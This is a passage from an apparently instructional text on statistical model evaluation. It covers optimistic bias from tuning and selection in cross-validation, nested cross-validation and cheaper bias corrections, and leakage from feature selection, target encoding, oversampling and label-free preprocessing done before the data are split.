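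An ordinary cross-validation score can be right by accident, because training on fewer cases makes it pessimistic and selection makes it optimistic. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* describes simulations in which the selected model's estimated error was too low when each validation part held 40% of the cases and too high when it held 80%. The two biases cancel somewhere in between, but that point depends on the data, the modeling technique and the number of models in the search, so an analyst can't rely on it.

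### Two shortcuts on thirteen real data sets

Gene data with 6,000 features and 40 samples are an extreme case. Cawley and Talbot measured the effect of two common shortcuts on their 13 standard data sets, which have 2 to 60 features and at least 140 training cases. They used the basic version of kernel ridge regression as the classifier, with only two hyperparameters.

One shortcut is to tune once on all the data and then run cross-validation with the settings fixed. Each model is then tested on data that was also used to choose its settings. Cawley and Talbot compared this with tuning separately for each of the ten folds. Tuning once gave a lower error estimate on all 13 data sets. The median difference was 0.2 percentage points, and the largest was 1.19 points, on the breast cancer data (26.28% instead of 27.47%). On 11 of the data sets, the difference was more than twice its standard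 error.

A difference of 0.2 percentage points can matter when comparing methods, even though it would matter little to a hospital. When Cawley and Talbot properly tuned kernel ridge regression and two similar classifiers, the three classifiers had error rates between 26.5% and 26.7% on the breast cancer data. The optimism from tuning once was several times as large as the differences between them.

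The other shortcut, which Cawley and Talbot call the "median" protocol, had been popular since 2001. The 13 data sets each come with 100 ready-made splits into training and test data (20 for two of the larger ones). Under this protocol, a researcher tunes the classifier on only the first five training sets, takes the median of the five values for each hyperparameter, and uses these medians for all the splits. This saved much time on the computers of the day. For kernel ridge regression, it also lowered the error on 11 of the 13 data sets, by as much as 1.01 points on the heart disease data, and raised it slightly on the other two, *twonorm* and *waveform*.

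Part of the optimism may come from reusing cases, since patients from the first five training sets appear in later test sets. But the median of five noisy choices is also better, on average, than any one of them, so the protocol tests a model with better settings than a single search would normally find. To check whether this alone could produce optimism, Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison on artificial data in which no case appeared in more than one set. The median protocol still gave clearly lower errors.

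The protocol also distorted rankings. With proper tuning, the three classifiers were practically tied, and their average ranks over the 13 data sets were 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. When Cawley and Talbot used the median protocol for kernel ridge regression alone, its average rank improved to 1.2 and it appeared significantly better than the others. The comparison was still unfair when all three classifiers used the protocol. On the heart disease data, kernel ridge regression gained 1.01 points and a Gaussian process classifier gained only 0.27.

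In a further experiment, they varied the noise in model selection for kernel ridge regression by changing the number of validation splits used to compute each score. With five or fewer splits, the chosen settings were poor, and proper evaluation ranked the method poorly. The median protocol hid this weakness. It favored the method most when selection was least reliable, so a researcher can't correct for the bias by adding the same allowance to every method's error.

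### Is nesting excessive for choosing a classifier?

Gavin Cawley also co-wrote the best-known argument against routine nesting. Wainer and Cawley asked whether using nested cross-validation leads practitioners to better classifiers than using ordinary cross-validation, which they call "flat". They tested 12 algorithms on 115 two-class data sets, making six random half-and-half splits of each data set. In each split, they scored every algorithm with both methods on one half and selected each method's top scorer. They then trained the selected algorithms on that half and measured their accuracy on the other.

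When choosing among random forests, support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel and gradient boosting, the two methods selected the same algorithm 71% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. With all 12 algorithms, they selected the same one 62% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Results for the three leading algorithms were similar when Wainer and Cawley replaced accuracy with AUC (76% agreement) or with the F1 score (78%), which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right.

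When the methods disagreed, the two algorithms they selected usually performed almost equally well. Wainer and Cawley judged this by comparing the difference in accuracy with the error in the nested estimate. For each division, they measured the gap between each selected algorithm's nested estimate and its accuracy on the other half, and kept the smaller gap. They averaged these gaps over the six divisions to get a threshold, which had a median of 0.41 points. The differences in accuracy were significantly smaller than this threshold, both for the three leading algorithms and for all 12.

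The threshold is strict on most data sets but loose on the noisiest, where it reached 8 points. The study is therefore good evidence that nesting seldom leads to a noticeably better choice, but it doesn't rule out a real loss from skipping nesting on a particular small data set. It also covers only algorithms with one to three hyperparameters. Wainer and Cawley are less confident about comparisons in which some algorithms have many more hyperparameters than others, and give XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, as an example. Cawley and Talbot's flexible kernel classifier is another example, because it has a separate scale for each feature.

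A flat score can lead to the right choice of algorithm and still be too high, so none of this justifies reporting it as an estimate of performance. Wainer and Cawley say that the flat estimate is too optimistic, and they limit their conclusion to practitioners who want to pick an algorithm. A researcher who wants to show that one algorithm is better than another still needs nesting. In Wainer and Cawley's data, gradient boosting had the best average rank by flat scores but came third by nested scores, while random forests moved from third to first. Gradient boosting had one more hyperparameter than either of its closest rivals, which they suspect gave it more room to overfit the validation data.

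The hospital team can therefore choose its model by flat cross-validation, as it already does in step 7. To publish an accuracy estimate, it needs the outer loop, a test set, or a correction for the upward bias in the selected model's score.

### Corrections that need no extra fits

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, estimate the optimism from results that every cross-validation already produces. Let eₖ(θ) be the error of configuration θ on fold k, let θ̂ be the overall winner, and let θ̂ₖ be the configuration with the lowest error on fold k alone. With F folds, the estimated bias is

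(1/F) Σₖ [eₖ(θ̂) − eₖ(θ̂ₖ)],

and the analyst adds it to the winner's cross-validation error. Suppose configuration A has errors of 20%, 24% and 16% on three folds, and B has 26%, 18% and 22%. A wins with an average of 20%. It also has the lowest error on two of the folds, but on the remaining one it is 6 points worse than B. The estimated bias is (0 + 6 + 0)/3 = 2 points, and the corrected error is 22%.

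One experiment with the method used gene activity data from 128 tissue samples, half for training and half for testing. The selected version of shrunken centroids had a cross-validation error of 4.7%. The correction of 2.7 percentage points raised this to 7.4%, close to the test error of 8%. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

The correction was less reliable in their simulations. The table gives average errors from 10-fold cross-validation on data sets with 40 cases, 1,000 features and no signal. The true error is 50% throughout.

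| Classifier | Winner's cross-validation error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 38.4% | 51.1% |
| Support vector machine | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| Decision tree | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| Nearest neighbors | 43.0% | 57.7% |
| Gradient boosting | 43.2% | 55.2% |

Tibshirani and Tibshirani suggest that the method overcorrects for the last two classifiers because a fold of four cases gives erratic results. The calculation for equally good configurations points to a more general reason. If the noise in each score has standard deviation σ, the winner's error is about σ·m(K) too low. A single fold has only 1/F of the cases, so its noise is √F times as large, and the lowest error on a fold is about √F·σ·m(K) too low. The correction is the difference,

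σ·m(K)·(√F − 1).

Noise that all configurations share cancels out and doesn't affect the ratio. The correction is therefore 2.2 times the true bias with ten folds and 1.2 times with five. The results for nearest neighbors are close to these ratios, with a bias of 7.0 points and a correction of 14.7 points with ten folds and 9.4 with five. Four or five folds are a better choice than ten when using this method on many similar configurations.

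Tibshirani and Tibshirani conclude that the optimistic bias in the winning model's score is a problem only when features far outnumber cases. Cawley and Talbot's results don't support such a general rule, since the largest bias they found from tuning only once was on data with nine features. In both studies, the size of the bias varies greatly from one classifier to another.

A different correction comes from Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*. During cross-validation, each configuration makes one prediction for every patient from a model that didn't train on that patient. The hospital team can store these predictions in a table with 300 rows and 30 columns, and then proceed as follows:

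1. Draw 300 rows at random with replacement. Some patients appear more than once, and on average about 110 don't appear at all.
2. Find the configuration that performs best on the rows drawn.
3. Score this configuration on the patients who don't appear.
4. Repeat many times and average the scores.

Each round imitates selection on one group of patients and evaluation on another without training any new models, so the hospital team would need 151 fits instead of 906. The method works with any performance measure, including AUC. Tsamardinos and colleagues report that it has less bias and variance than nested cross-validation or the correction by Tibshirani and Tibshirani. A variant in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) draws whole folds instead of patients. With ten folds, this is faster because a table of 1,000 rows shrinks to ten, but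 a typical round leaves only three or four folds for scoring.

The bootstrap repeats only the last step of the search, the choice of the winner. That is enough for a fixed grid or a random search. In Bayesian optimization, however, earlier scores from all the patients determine which configurations enter the table. The bootstrap can't correct for this, or for preprocessing that the team fitted on all the data before cross-validation. Correcting for either requires a separate test set or an outer loop that repeats every step.

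### Why the usual margins of error are too narrow

An estimate can be free of selection bias and still have a misleading margin of error. Bates and colleagues trace the problem to small correlations between the errors on different cases. Let a₁ be the variance of the error on one case, a₂ the covariance between two cases in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between two cases in different folds. For n cases and F folds, the variance of the average error is

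[a₁ + (n/F − 1)·a₂ + (n − n/F)·a₃]/n.

The usual formula keeps only a₁/n. With 90 cases and ten folds, as in the earlier difficult setting, it omits 8·a₂ + 81·a₃ from the numerator, so even tiny covariances add up. The true variance there was 2.65 times the formula's estimate, and an average correlation of less than 2% between the errors is enough to produce that gap. Intervals from nested cross-validation have the same weakness if the analyst treats the outer errors as independent. In Simon Roth's study, nominal 95% intervals had only 55% coverage.

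Bates and colleagues propose a remedy that they also call nested cross-validation, although it has nothing to do with tuning. They set one fold aside, run ordinary cross-validation on the others, and compare the resulting estimate with the error on the fold set aside. If Ê is the estimate, E the true error of the model trained on the other folds, and H the average error on the fold set aside, then

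E[(Ê − E)²] = E[(Ê − H)²] − E[(H − E)²],

where E[·] is an expectation. The analyst can estimate both terms on the right from the data, and the result shows how wide the interval should be. In one simulation with 200 cases and 1,000 features, the usual intervals missed the fitted model's true error 21% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The new intervals were 1.7 times as wide and missed it 8% of the time.

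The method takes a lot of computation. One division into ten folds requires 100 fits, and Bates and colleagues used 200 random divisions. For a tuned model, each fit would become a full tuning search. The usual intervals are less of a problem when data are plentiful. In Bates and colleagues' simulations of linear regression with 20 features, they became adequate at about 400 cases.

Their result that the score is independent of the fitted model's error in ordinary linear regression holds because the error depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients, while the score depends only on the residuals (the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes). For given feature values, the coefficients and residuals are independent. If a second study had patients with exactly the same feature values but new outcomes, its cross-validation score would be just as informative about the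 first study's model as the first study's own score. This is a further reason to read a nested score as a measure of the search procedure.

### How much the outer loop changes in practice

In two studies from autumn 2026, the outer loop made only a small difference. Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, reanalyzed a public data set of 400 patient records. They ranked 54 combinations of preprocessing and classifier that kept all the records. When they nested the entire selection, accuracy was 98.45%, 0.95 percentage points below the top-ranked combination's score on the same folds. The selected combination varied across outer folds. The classes are very easy to separate, so a search has little room to inflate the accuracy. The estimated error rate, though, rose from 0.6% to 1.55%.

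According to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, the bias from model selection may be negligible if an analyst compares only a few stable models. An outer loop is most useful when data are scarce, the signal is weak, and the search is large or has many hyperparameters. Under these conditions, a test set would also be too small to give a precise estimate.

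In *Age-Associated Plasma Protein Signatures and Proteomic Age Estimation*, Arbatskiy, Balandin and colleagues (2026) predicted the ages of 350 people from 222 groups of blood proteins. The best combination of algorithm and number of proteins had an average error of 8.90 years in repeated cross-validation. Nested cross-validation, which chose both in an inner loop, gave 9.10 years. But the laboratory had processed the samples in 27 batches, and ages differed strongly between batches. A model given only each sample's place in the processing order predicted age with an error of 3.98 years. When the researchers kept whole batches out of training, the protein model's error rose to between 10.56 and 11.87 years. Nesting had corrected for selection, which had lowered the error estimate by 0.2 years, but its random outer folds still put samples from the same batch in both the training and scoring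 data.

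## What goes wrong when preprocessing uses the labels before the data are split?

Supervised preprocessing means preparing the data using the labels, such as by keeping only the features that correlate with the outcome. If an analyst does this to all the cases before cross-validation, the score can be almost perfect even when the features have nothing to do with the outcome. Nested cross-validation doesn't help if both loops start from the prepared data.

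### Selecting features from noise

Suppose an analyst has 50 cases, 25 in each of two classes, and 5,000 features of random numbers. Every classifier then has a true error of 50%. The analyst calculates each feature's correlation with the label over all 50 cases, keeps the 100 features with the strongest correlations, and runs 10-fold cross-validation on a classifier, such as logistic regression, that uses only those 100. *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap*, a set of course slides, describes this example and gives the cross-validation error as zero.

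This result starts with chance correlations. With 50 cases, the sample correlation between a random feature and the label has a standard deviation of 1/√49, or about 0.14. Among 5,000 such features, about one will have a correlation stronger than 0.5 in either direction. The 100 most strongly correlated features will have an average correlation strength of about 0.37, and the weakest of them will be near 0.33.

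These correlations also hold in the folds that are left out. Code the label y as +1 or −1, rescale each feature x to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and reverse the sign of any feature with a negative correlation. The correlation is then an average over the 50 cases:

r = (1/50) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

For the kept features, this average is about 0.37. The selection treated all 50 cases alike, so each of them has the same expected share in it:

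E[yᵢxᵢ | feature kept] ≈ 0.37 for every case i.

Suppose an analyst uses the labels of all 50 cases to select features, then sets aside five cases as a fold. Their labels influenced which features the analyst kept, so on average the features fit these five cases as well as they fit the other 45.

A single feature with a correlation of 0.37 predicts poorly, but a hundred of them together predict very well. Take a simple classifier that adds up the 100 features and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. For a held-out case, the sum multiplied by the label averages 100 × 0.37 = 37. The noise in the features is independent, so it largely cancels, and the standard deviation of the sum is only about √100 × √(1 − 0.37²) = 9.3. A wrong prediction requires a deviation of four standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. For m kept features with an average correlation r, the apparent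 error is roughly

Φ(−r√m / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z.

To run the example correctly, the analyst first sets five cases aside, then calculates the correlations on the other 45, keeps the top 100 features and trains the classifier. The kept features have an average correlation of about 0.39 in the training cases. In the five held-out cases, the expected value of yᵢxᵢ is zero because those cases had no part in the selection. The analyst repeats the selection in each of the ten turns, usually getting a different set of 100 features, and the error returns to 50% on average. A single run can still give an error rate far from 50%, since the standard error of an error rate near 50% on 50 cases is at least 7 percentage points.

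### How the size of the leak depends on the data

The table applies the same formula to data without signal, where the true error is always 50%, to show how quickly the problem grows or shrinks.

| Cases | Features | Features kept | Average correlation of kept features | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.37 | under 0.01% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.19 | 3% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.12 | 12% |
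| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 35% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.19 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 50,000 | 20 | 0.08 | 35% |

Having more cases reduces the bias because chance correlations shrink as the square root of the sample size grows. Having more features to choose from increases the bias, but slowly, for the same reason that the best of 1,000 configurations benefits only slightly more from chance than the best of 30. Keeping more of the selected features also lowers the apparent error, since each one adds a little false evidence.

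These figures can be compared with two published simulations. *Cross-Validation Gone Wrong*, an online tutorial, reports that a gradient boosting classifier reached 60.85% accuracy on 2,000 cases after the best 20 of 50,000 noise features were selected. The formula predicts 65% for a simple sum, which is reasonable agreement because gradient boosting is not well suited to adding up many weak features. *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of Stanford course notes, reports a cross-validation error of 3% on noise, and close to 50% when the selection is repeated in every fold. For the simulation the notes describe, which keeps 20 of 1,000 genes from 200 people, the error should be nearer 20%, so the 3% probably comes from a setup with more features or fewer people.

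This mistake is easy to make in good faith. The textbook section *A Case Study* describes a researcher with 150 samples, 75 from each class, and about 10,000 predictors, who wanted an accuracy of at least 80%. A broad search produced a best cross-validation accuracy of just under 60%. The researcher reasoned that irrelevant predictors were obscuring the useful ones, ranked all the predictors with a t-test (which compares the averages of the two classes), and kept the top 300. A plot of the samples along the two main directions of variation in these 300 predictors then showed the classes almost perfectly separated. *A Case Study* reports that the same procedure also separated the classes well when applied to random numbers of the same dimensions. Clear separation in such a plot therefore doesn't rule out leakage, because the plot uses the selected predictors and the same samples used to select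 them.

### Gene-expression data

By 2002, several research groups had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumors with almost no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) reexamined two of the data sets used in these reports in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*. One had 62 colon tissue samples, 40 from tumors and 22 normal, with measurements of 2,000 genes. The other had 72 samples from two types of leukemia, with measurements of 7,129 genes.

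Ambroise and McLachlan first reproduced the published results with a linear classifier, Fisher's rule, adding genes one at a time according to the leave-one-out error. With three genes, that error was 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukemia data. They then ran 10-fold cross-validation, repeating the gene selection inside each training set. The error rose to about 15% on the colon data, for rules with more than seven genes, and to about 5% on the leukemia data. Even these figures may be slightly too low, because Ambroise and McLachlan had already used all the samples to cut each data set to 400 genes. They did this to save computing time and chose to ignore the small bias it caused.

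One of the earlier groups picked its genes using the full data set, then split the data at random 200 times, training its rule on one part and testing it on the other. With three genes and 5% of the samples in the test part, it found errors of 10.7% and 0%. Although the group didn't fit the rule to the test samples, it had already used them to choose the genes.

Ambroise and McLachlan also tested a support vector machine that starts with all the genes and repeatedly discards those with the smallest weights. They split the colon data into halves 50 times and selected genes without using the test half. The lowest average test error was 17.5%, with 26 genes. To see how the leak affected the error when there was no signal, they shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times and ran the same gene selection on each shuffled set. The uncorrected leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128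 genes and around 10% with eight.

The corrected error estimates for the shuffled data were between 40% and 45%, which is about right for a useless rule here because the classes are unequal. A rule that guesses "tumor" at random for 40 of the 62 samples is wrong 2 × (40/62) × (22/62) = 46% of the time.

Ambroise and McLachlan recommend two corrections. The simpler is the 10-fold cross-validation they ran on both data sets, which they call "external" to the gene selection and prefer to leave-one-out for its lower variance. The other is the .632+ bootstrap. It draws samples with replacement, reruns the selection and the fitting on each, and records the error B on the tissues left out of the draw. Since B is too high (a draw contains only about 63% of the distinct tissues) and the training error A is too low, the method combines them:

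estimate = (1 − w)·A + w·B, with w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368R) and R = (B − A)/(γ − A).

γ is the error of a useless rule, and R measures how badly the rule overfits. If A is 0, B is 20% and γ is 46%, then R is 0.43, w is 0.75 and the estimate is about 15%. The weight w rises from 0.632 with no overfitting to 1 with complete overfitting, when the training error no longer counts. On the colon data, this estimate was more biased than external cross-validation but had a slightly smaller typical error.

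The bias was smaller for leukemia, even though those data had more than three times as many genes. Ambroise and McLachlan attributed this to the two leukemia types being easier to tell apart. When the true signal is strong, gene selection finds mostly the same useful genes with or without the held-out samples, and there are few errors that leakage could remove from the estimate. Similarly, the estimated bias for the colon data was almost zero after they deleted six samples with doubtful labels. They point out that deleting samples is a poor remedy, because any rule will look good once the difficult ones are gone.

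### A smaller leak in a 2026 study

With more cases and some real signal, the leak may inflate the estimate too little to be noticed. Cangas Caiza (2026), in *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers for predicting mild cognitive impairment*, compared blood and spinal fluid tests for predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia. In an earlier round of the analysis, which selected proteins using all the data, a test measuring about 7,000 spinal fluid proteins had an AUC of 0.773. When Cangas Caiza repeated the selection inside each training fold, the AUC was 0.737.

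A difference of 0.036 would not have made anyone suspicious, and it is within the margin of error. The final analysis, on 417 people, gives the protein test an AUC of 0.758, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.80. But the leak matters because the study was meant to decide whether expensive tests are worth their cost. In the final results, the protein test's AUC was only 0.011 higher than that of the standard spinal fluid markers, on partly different groups of people. A leak that inflates only the test with thousands of features can easily reverse such a close comparison.

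Selecting features separately in each fold can produce different sets, which makes it unclear which features to report. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that with thousands of genes, the set chosen in one fold will generally share only a few genes with the set chosen on all the data. Arbatskiy and colleagues, who predicted age from 222 groups of blood proteins, found much more stable sets. The eight proteins they selected on the full data were exactly those selected in two of the five training sets, and seven of the eight were selected in each of the other three. Their cross-validation error still applies to the selection strategy, so the fixed list needs testing on new people.

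### When labels become a feature

Sometimes an analyst uses the labels to build a new feature and then includes it in a second model. *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* gives an example from a 2002 breast cancer study, with 4,918 genes measured in 78 patients. The researchers selected the 70 genes that correlated most strongly with the patients' prognosis and built a classifier from them. They then put its predictions for the same 78 patients into a logistic regression with clinical predictors such as age and tumor size. The gene classifier appeared to be by far the strongest predictor. A positive prediction multiplied the odds of the outcome by about 60, with the clinical predictors held fixed.

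This comparison is unfair because only the gene classifier was fitted to these patients' outcomes. The slides describe a remedy called pre-validation. It divides the patients into 13 groups of six and predicts each group's outcomes using genes selected and a rule fitted on the other 12 groups. With these predictions in the logistic regression, the classifier's odds ratio fell from 60 to 4.7. The evidence for the classifier was then about as strong as for one of the clinical predictors, the growth of the tumor into blood vessels.

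Target encoding does something similar with a single column. Many learning algorithms need numeric inputs, and a categorical feature such as the referring clinic may have dozens of values. Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of its cases. If 1 of a clinic's 4 patients returned to the hospital within a month, all 4 get the value 0.25.

Suppose the hospital team calculates these averages from all its patients before splitting. For patient i, from a clinic with c patients, the encoded value is

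xᵢ = (1/c)·yᵢ + ((c − 1)/c)·(average outcome of the other c − 1 patients).

The patient's own label enters the feature with weight 1/c. If the clinic has sent only one patient, the feature is the label.

The damage can be calculated for a feature that is useless, so that the outcomes are independent of the clinic and all have the same variance v. The average of c outcomes has variance v/c. Its covariance with yᵢ is also v/c, because only the patient's own label contributes to it. The correlation between feature and label is therefore

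(v/c) / √(v · v/c) = 1/√c.

With four patients per clinic, a meaningless feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, in the held-out folds as well as in training. If 20% of patients return, its AUC is about 0.83, compared with about 0.66 for 20 patients per clinic and 0.57 for 100. Encoding before the split is thus most dangerous for columns with many rare values, such as postal codes or product numbers. Analysts often pull the averages of small categories toward the overall mean, as if each category had a few extra cases with average outcomes. Adding *a* such cases reduces the weight of the patient's own label from 1/*c* to about 1/(*c* + *a*), which weakens the leak but doesn't remove it.

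Calculating the averages from the training patients alone makes the score honest, but a second problem remains. The training patients' values still contain their own labels, so the model learns to rely on a feature that will be much less informative for new patients. Out-of-fold encoding deals with both:

1. Set the scoring fold aside and don't use its labels.
2. Divide the training patients into inner folds. Encode each inner fold with averages from the other inner folds.
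3. Train the model on these values.
4. Encode the scoring fold with averages from all the training patients.

Leaving out only the patient's own label in step 2 still leaks that label. In the clinic with one return among four patients, the patient who returned would get 0/3 and the other three would get 1/3. A flexible model can learn that, within a clinic, the lower value means a return. The effect is weaker with larger inner folds.

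Ordered encoding puts the training patients in a random order and encodes each one using only those who came before. If the four patients' outcomes in this order are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the method adds one extra case with the overall rate of 0.2, the encoded values are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. No value is computed from the patient's own outcome. The first patients in each category get values based on very little data, so averaging over several random orders helps. CatBoost, the tree-based method that was prone to overtuning in the searches described earlier, encodes categories this way.

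### Oversampling before the split

Oversampling adds cases of a rare class so that a classifier can't do well by ignoring it. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) list oversampling and filling in missing values among the steps that build the final data set. In *Don’t Push the Button! Exploring Data Leakage Risks in Machine Learning*, they warn that such steps can cause leakage when an analyst applies them to the wrong part of the data.

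In the hospital data, 60 of 300 patients returned. The team could copy each returning patient's record three times, which would give 240 cases in each class, and then run 10-fold cross-validation on the 480 cases. The chance that all four copies of a patient land in the same fold is about 1 in 1,000, so almost every returning patient in a scoring fold has an exact copy in the training data.

A one-nearest-neighbor classifier shows how much this can matter. Suppose the features are pure noise. The classifier finds the copy of nearly every returning patient and labels that patient correctly. A patient who didn't return has no copy, but the nearest training case is another patient who didn't return about 78% of the time, because these patients occupy more of the distinct positions in the data. The apparent accuracy is about 89% and the apparent AUC about 0.89. On new patients, the same classifier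 would identify only about 20% of those who return, and its AUC would be 0.5.

The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) creates new cases in place of exact copies. It takes a case x from the rare class, picks one of its nearest neighbors x′ in that class, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = x + u(x′ − x), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

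If the team makes 180 synthetic patients from the 60 real ones, each real patient is the starting point for three and, on average, the chosen neighbor for another three. So for a real patient in the scoring fold, the training data will usually include several similar synthetic patients made from that patient, all with the correct label. The scoring fold also contains synthetic patients, which are easier to classify than new real patients would be because they lie between real patients in the training data.

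Many studies had reported near-perfect prediction of preterm birth from a public database of recordings of the uterus's electrical activity. In 2021, Gilles Vandewiele and colleagues traced a series of these implausibly good results to oversampling before splitting the data. When they reproduced studies that had made this mistake and then oversampled only the training data, the near-perfect scores disappeared.

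Oversampling before the split also changes the mix of patients the model is scored on. Half of the 480 cases are returning patients, compared with a fifth of the real ones, so the measured accuracy doesn't apply to the hospital's actual patients. The same is true of the share of positive predictions that are correct, which depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Randomly discarding cases of the common class before the split creates no copies, but it distorts the proportions in the same way. The team should split first, rebalance only the training part of each turn, and score the model on real patients in their original proportions.

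## Is preprocessing that ignores the labels safe before the split?

Unsupervised preprocessing transforms the features without using the labels, for example by rescaling them, filling in missing values, merging rare categories or dropping features that barely vary. Many statisticians have thought it safe to do this on the full data set before cross-validation. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, tells analysts to leave cases out before any selection step, except when the selection ignores the labels. An analyst with 50 cases may first pick the 1,000 features with the highest variance across all 50, because this filter "does not give the predictors an unfair advantage".

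There is a sound argument for this exception. When the features are pure noise and the two classes are equally common, features selected by variance carry no information about the held-out labels, so the classifier will be right half the time on average. Selecting features by their correlation with the labels before the split produces near-perfect scores on the same kind of data.

But the argument only covers data without signal, and only a score such as accuracy on balanced classes. Moscovich and Rosset showed that in other situations unsupervised preprocessing before the split can make the score too good or too bad.

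### How a held-out case differs from a new one

Suppose an analyst fits a transformation to the features of all n + m cases, trains a model on n of them and scores it on the other m. Moscovich and Rosset define the bias as

bias = E[validation error − generalization error].

Both errors belong to the same fitted model, so the bias doesn't include the usual pessimism from training on fewer cases. A negative bias means the model looks better than it is.

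If the transformation came from other data, the m held-out cases would be like new cases, and the bias would be zero. When the held-out cases help to fit the transformation, their transformed values have a different distribution from those of new cases. For example, centering subtracts a feature's average from every value. If the feature has variance v and the average comes from N cases, the centered value of each of those cases has variance v(1 − 1/N), because the case pulls the average toward itself. The centered value of a new case has variance v(1 + 1/N). With 50 cases, the variances are 0.98v and 1.02v.

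The effect of label-free preprocessing before the split depends on the learning algorithm. Linear regression with an intercept makes the same predictions whatever constant is subtracted from a feature, so centering with the mean of all the data does no harm. Decision trees split on the order of the values, which rescaling doesn't change. Other combinations of transformation and algorithm are more sensitive.

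### Merging rare categories

Suppose the hospital team wants to predict a number, such as length of stay, from the clinic that referred the patient. There are C equally common clinics, and their true average outcomes, on a suitable scale, come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. To keep the example simple, all patients from the same clinic have the same outcome.

The team has n training patients and holds out one more. Before the split, it merges every clinic that appears only once among the n + 1 patients into a "rare" group, and it predicts 0 for that group. For any other clinic, it predicts the average outcome of the clinic's training patients, which is exactly right. The expected squared error therefore equals the probability that a patient's clinic is in the rare group.

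For the held-out patient, this happens only if no training patient came from the same clinic:

P(rare, held-out patient) = (1 − 1/C)ⁿ.

For a new patient, it happens if the clinic appears at most once among the n + 1 patients:

P(rare, new patient) = (1 − 1/C)ⁿ⁺¹ + ((n + 1)/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

bias = −(n/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ.

With 20 clinics and 20 training patients, the validation error is 0.36 and the true error is 0.72, a bias of −0.36. Predicting 0 for everybody would have an error of 1, so the model appears to remove 64% of the error but actually removes 28%.

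A clinic needs two patients to stay out of the rare group. The held-out patient counts as one of them, so one training patient from the same clinic is enough. A new patient isn't counted, so their clinic must have two patients in the existing data. The bias is exactly the probability that a new patient's clinic has only one patient in the training data and isn't the held-out patient's clinic.

The table applies these formulas to 20 clinics. The last column shows the validation error when the team uses only the training patients to decide which clinics are rare.

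| Training patients | Validation error, merging on all data | True error | Validation error, merging on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.037 |

The bias is largest when there are about as many patients as clinics. With 100 patients it shrinks to −0.03, although the validation error is still only a sixth of the true error. Merging on the training data gives nearly the right answer at every sample size, but is slightly pessimistic because it uses one patient fewer.

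Noise in the outcomes can reverse the sign. Let σ² be the variance of outcomes within a clinic. The held-out patient and a new patient get different treatment only when their clinic has a single training patient. The held-out patient then gets that one patient's outcome as a prediction, which adds σ² to the expected error. The new patient gets the prediction 0, which adds 1. The bias becomes

(σ² − 1)(n/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ.

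With 20 clinics, 20 training patients and σ = 1.5, the bias is +0.45. At this noise level, predicting from a single outcome is less accurate than guessing 0, so keeping a clinic out of the rare group makes the prediction worse. Moscovich and Rosset also simulated a stricter rule that merges categories with fewer than four cases. The bias was again negative or positive, depending on the noise and the number of held-out cases.

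### Filtering by variance

Moscovich and Rosset's main example tests the textbook's exception. They simulated outcomes as weighted sums of many features plus noise. A few features had a much larger spread and so more influence on the outcome. In one setting, five of the 100 features had five times the spread of the others. A filter kept the ten features with the highest variance across all the cases, and a linear regression used them. In another setting, the filter kept 100 of 1,000 features.

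Averaged over 100,000 runs, the validation error in these experiments was higher than the generalization error, so the leak made the model look worse than it was. A filter that ranks features by their variance across all cases, including the held-out ones, tends to select features in which some of those cases have unusually large values. A linear model multiplies each feature value by an estimated coefficient, so any error in the coefficient has a larger effect when the value is large. The held-out cases are therefore harder to predict than new cases. Moscovich and Rosset found a larger relative bias for features with heavy tails, where extreme values are more common.

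They also give an exact formula for a simplified version, with no noise, p independent normal features of equal spread, and a filter that keeps only the feature with the largest sum of squares. Let x be the held-out case's value in the selected feature. Let r be the correlation, over the training cases, between the selected feature and any other one, and let q be the other feature's sum of squares divided by the selected feature's. Then

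bias = E[((p − 1)·r²·q − 1)·(x² − 1)].

The factor x² − 1 is positive on average because the filter favors large values. The first factor reflects two opposing effects. Its r² term comes from errors in the coefficient, which picks up the influence of the features that the filter dropped. Its −1 appears because the selected feature accounts for more of the held-out case's outcome than it would for a new case. For 50 features, ten training cases and one held-out case, the bias is about +2.5, and the true error is about 51.

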